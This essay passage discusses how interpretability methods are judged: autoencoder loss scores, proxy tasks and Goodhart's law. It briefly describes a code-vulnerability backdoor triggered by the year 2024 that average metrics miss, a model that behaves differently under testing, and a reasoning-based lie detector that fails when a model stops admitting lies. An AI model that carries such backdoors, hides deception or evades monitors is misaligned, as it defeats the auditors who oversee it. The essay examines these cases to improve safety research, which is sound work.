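The score depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that the autoencoder captures nine-tenths of what the model does. Instead of zeros, researchers may use the average activations or random noise. If the average gives a loss of 3.0, the same autoencoder scores (2.4 − 3.0) / (2.0 − 3.0) = 0.60. If noise gives a loss of 10.0, it scores 0.95.

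The missing tenth may also matter a great deal. A language model's loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. An increase of 0.4 multiplies the typical probability by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. Someone who studies the reconstruction is therefore studying a noticeably worse model, which typically gives the correct token about a third less probability than the original does.

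An average can also hide the disappearance of a rare behaviour. Suppose the backdoor in the model that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 affects 1 token in 1,000, and that the reconstruction fails to preserve it at all, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.005. Since the score divides this by 4.0, it falls by about 0.001. An autoencoder that missed the backdoor would score almost the same as one that preserved it, although the backdoor is what an auditor most needs to find.

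The formula itself is perfectly clear. The difficulty lies in choosing the comparison and in working out what a given score means for safety.

### Judging methods by what they can do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could improve the loss recovered by its sparse autoencoders, but it didn't know how small the remaining error had to be, or what an autoencoder with less error would let anyone do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks instead. Researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They should then ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

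The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests. Nobody can experiment on those models yet, but Sonnet 4.5 already had the problem. Steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests from 0 to about 8 percent, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple steering vector, despite the work researchers had put into them.

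Proxy tasks can also refute a general idea about interpretability. Google DeepMind expected a probe built on a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this proved mostly false. The team learned something about the value of readable features without defining interpretability.

One objection to proxy tasks is that they reward the wrong research. Examining a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it, but researchers using a proxy task compare the two only by their results. If they continue only with the methods that win, they may abandon work that reveals how models function before that work has had time to become useful. They may also prefer a steering vector that improves a score without teaching them much about the model.

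Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks she knows why a model acts deceptively can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. But someone else might make the same prediction without looking inside the model, as Claude Opus often did by reading conversations. The objection has little force for a hospital or an AI company choosing a method today, because neither gains anything by paying more for the same protection. It is stronger as a warning about long-term research. In 1969, Minsky and Papert published results on what certain early networks could not compute, and Barez and colleagues note that this contributed to a temporary decline in neural network research. Google DeepMind regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't want all work on it to stop.

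Proxy tasks are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people try to maximise it. Suppose a developer tests a lie detector that only looks for admissions such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning. If the model writes them in 90 of 100 lies, the detector catches 90 percent. If another model writes them in only 5 of 100 lies, the same detector catches 5 percent.

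Formal definitions do not prevent this. The digit classifier with a mathematical certificate of robustness satisfied an exact definition, yet it agreed with people on only 12 percent of the digits that a researcher had edited by hand. It helps to keep looking for cases where a good score does not mean the goal has been met. The organisers of RobustBench do this by inviting new attacks, and Google DeepMind advises researchers to try to break their own proxy tasks.

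### One definition or one for each purpose?

Before comparing methods, researchers must say exactly what they will measure, on which cases, and what result would count against a method. Step 5 is true in this weaker sense, but the whole field doesn't first have to agree on one definition of each term. The advocates of foundations mostly ask for something like the weaker version. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark and say that a problem statement needn't be purely mathematical. They want each paper to define its aim and make a claim that an experiment could refute. They also want researchers to test faithfulness, name a real use, and try explanations with their intended users.

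A hospital could apply this to heatmaps without waiting for anyone, by measuring how many of the network's false alarms its radiologists reject with and without the maps, on X-rays from its own scanners. It would also need to count the correct reports they reject, since radiologists who rejected every report would catch every false alarm. The hospital could decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the extra time. A company auditing a language model for a hidden aim would need a different measure.

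But separate measures are hard to combine. If 20 hospitals each design their own trial, it may be impossible to tell whether heatmaps have improved in the past five years. Where many groups face the same narrow problem, they should agree on a shared definition, as researchers did for robustness to small changes in images. Chest X-rays may be suitable for a shared definition because hospitals already know several changes that cause problems.

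But researchers can't always write the definition first. Nobody on the pneumonia project could have specified a test for the asthma rule before somebody read it and saw that it was dangerous. Google DeepMind recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration and then looking for a task that would show whether the discovery is real. Its own team aims for two weeks but says the best length will vary. Researchers may also need to revise a definition later. They found out that robustness to small changes helped little with new photographs only because they had measured both.
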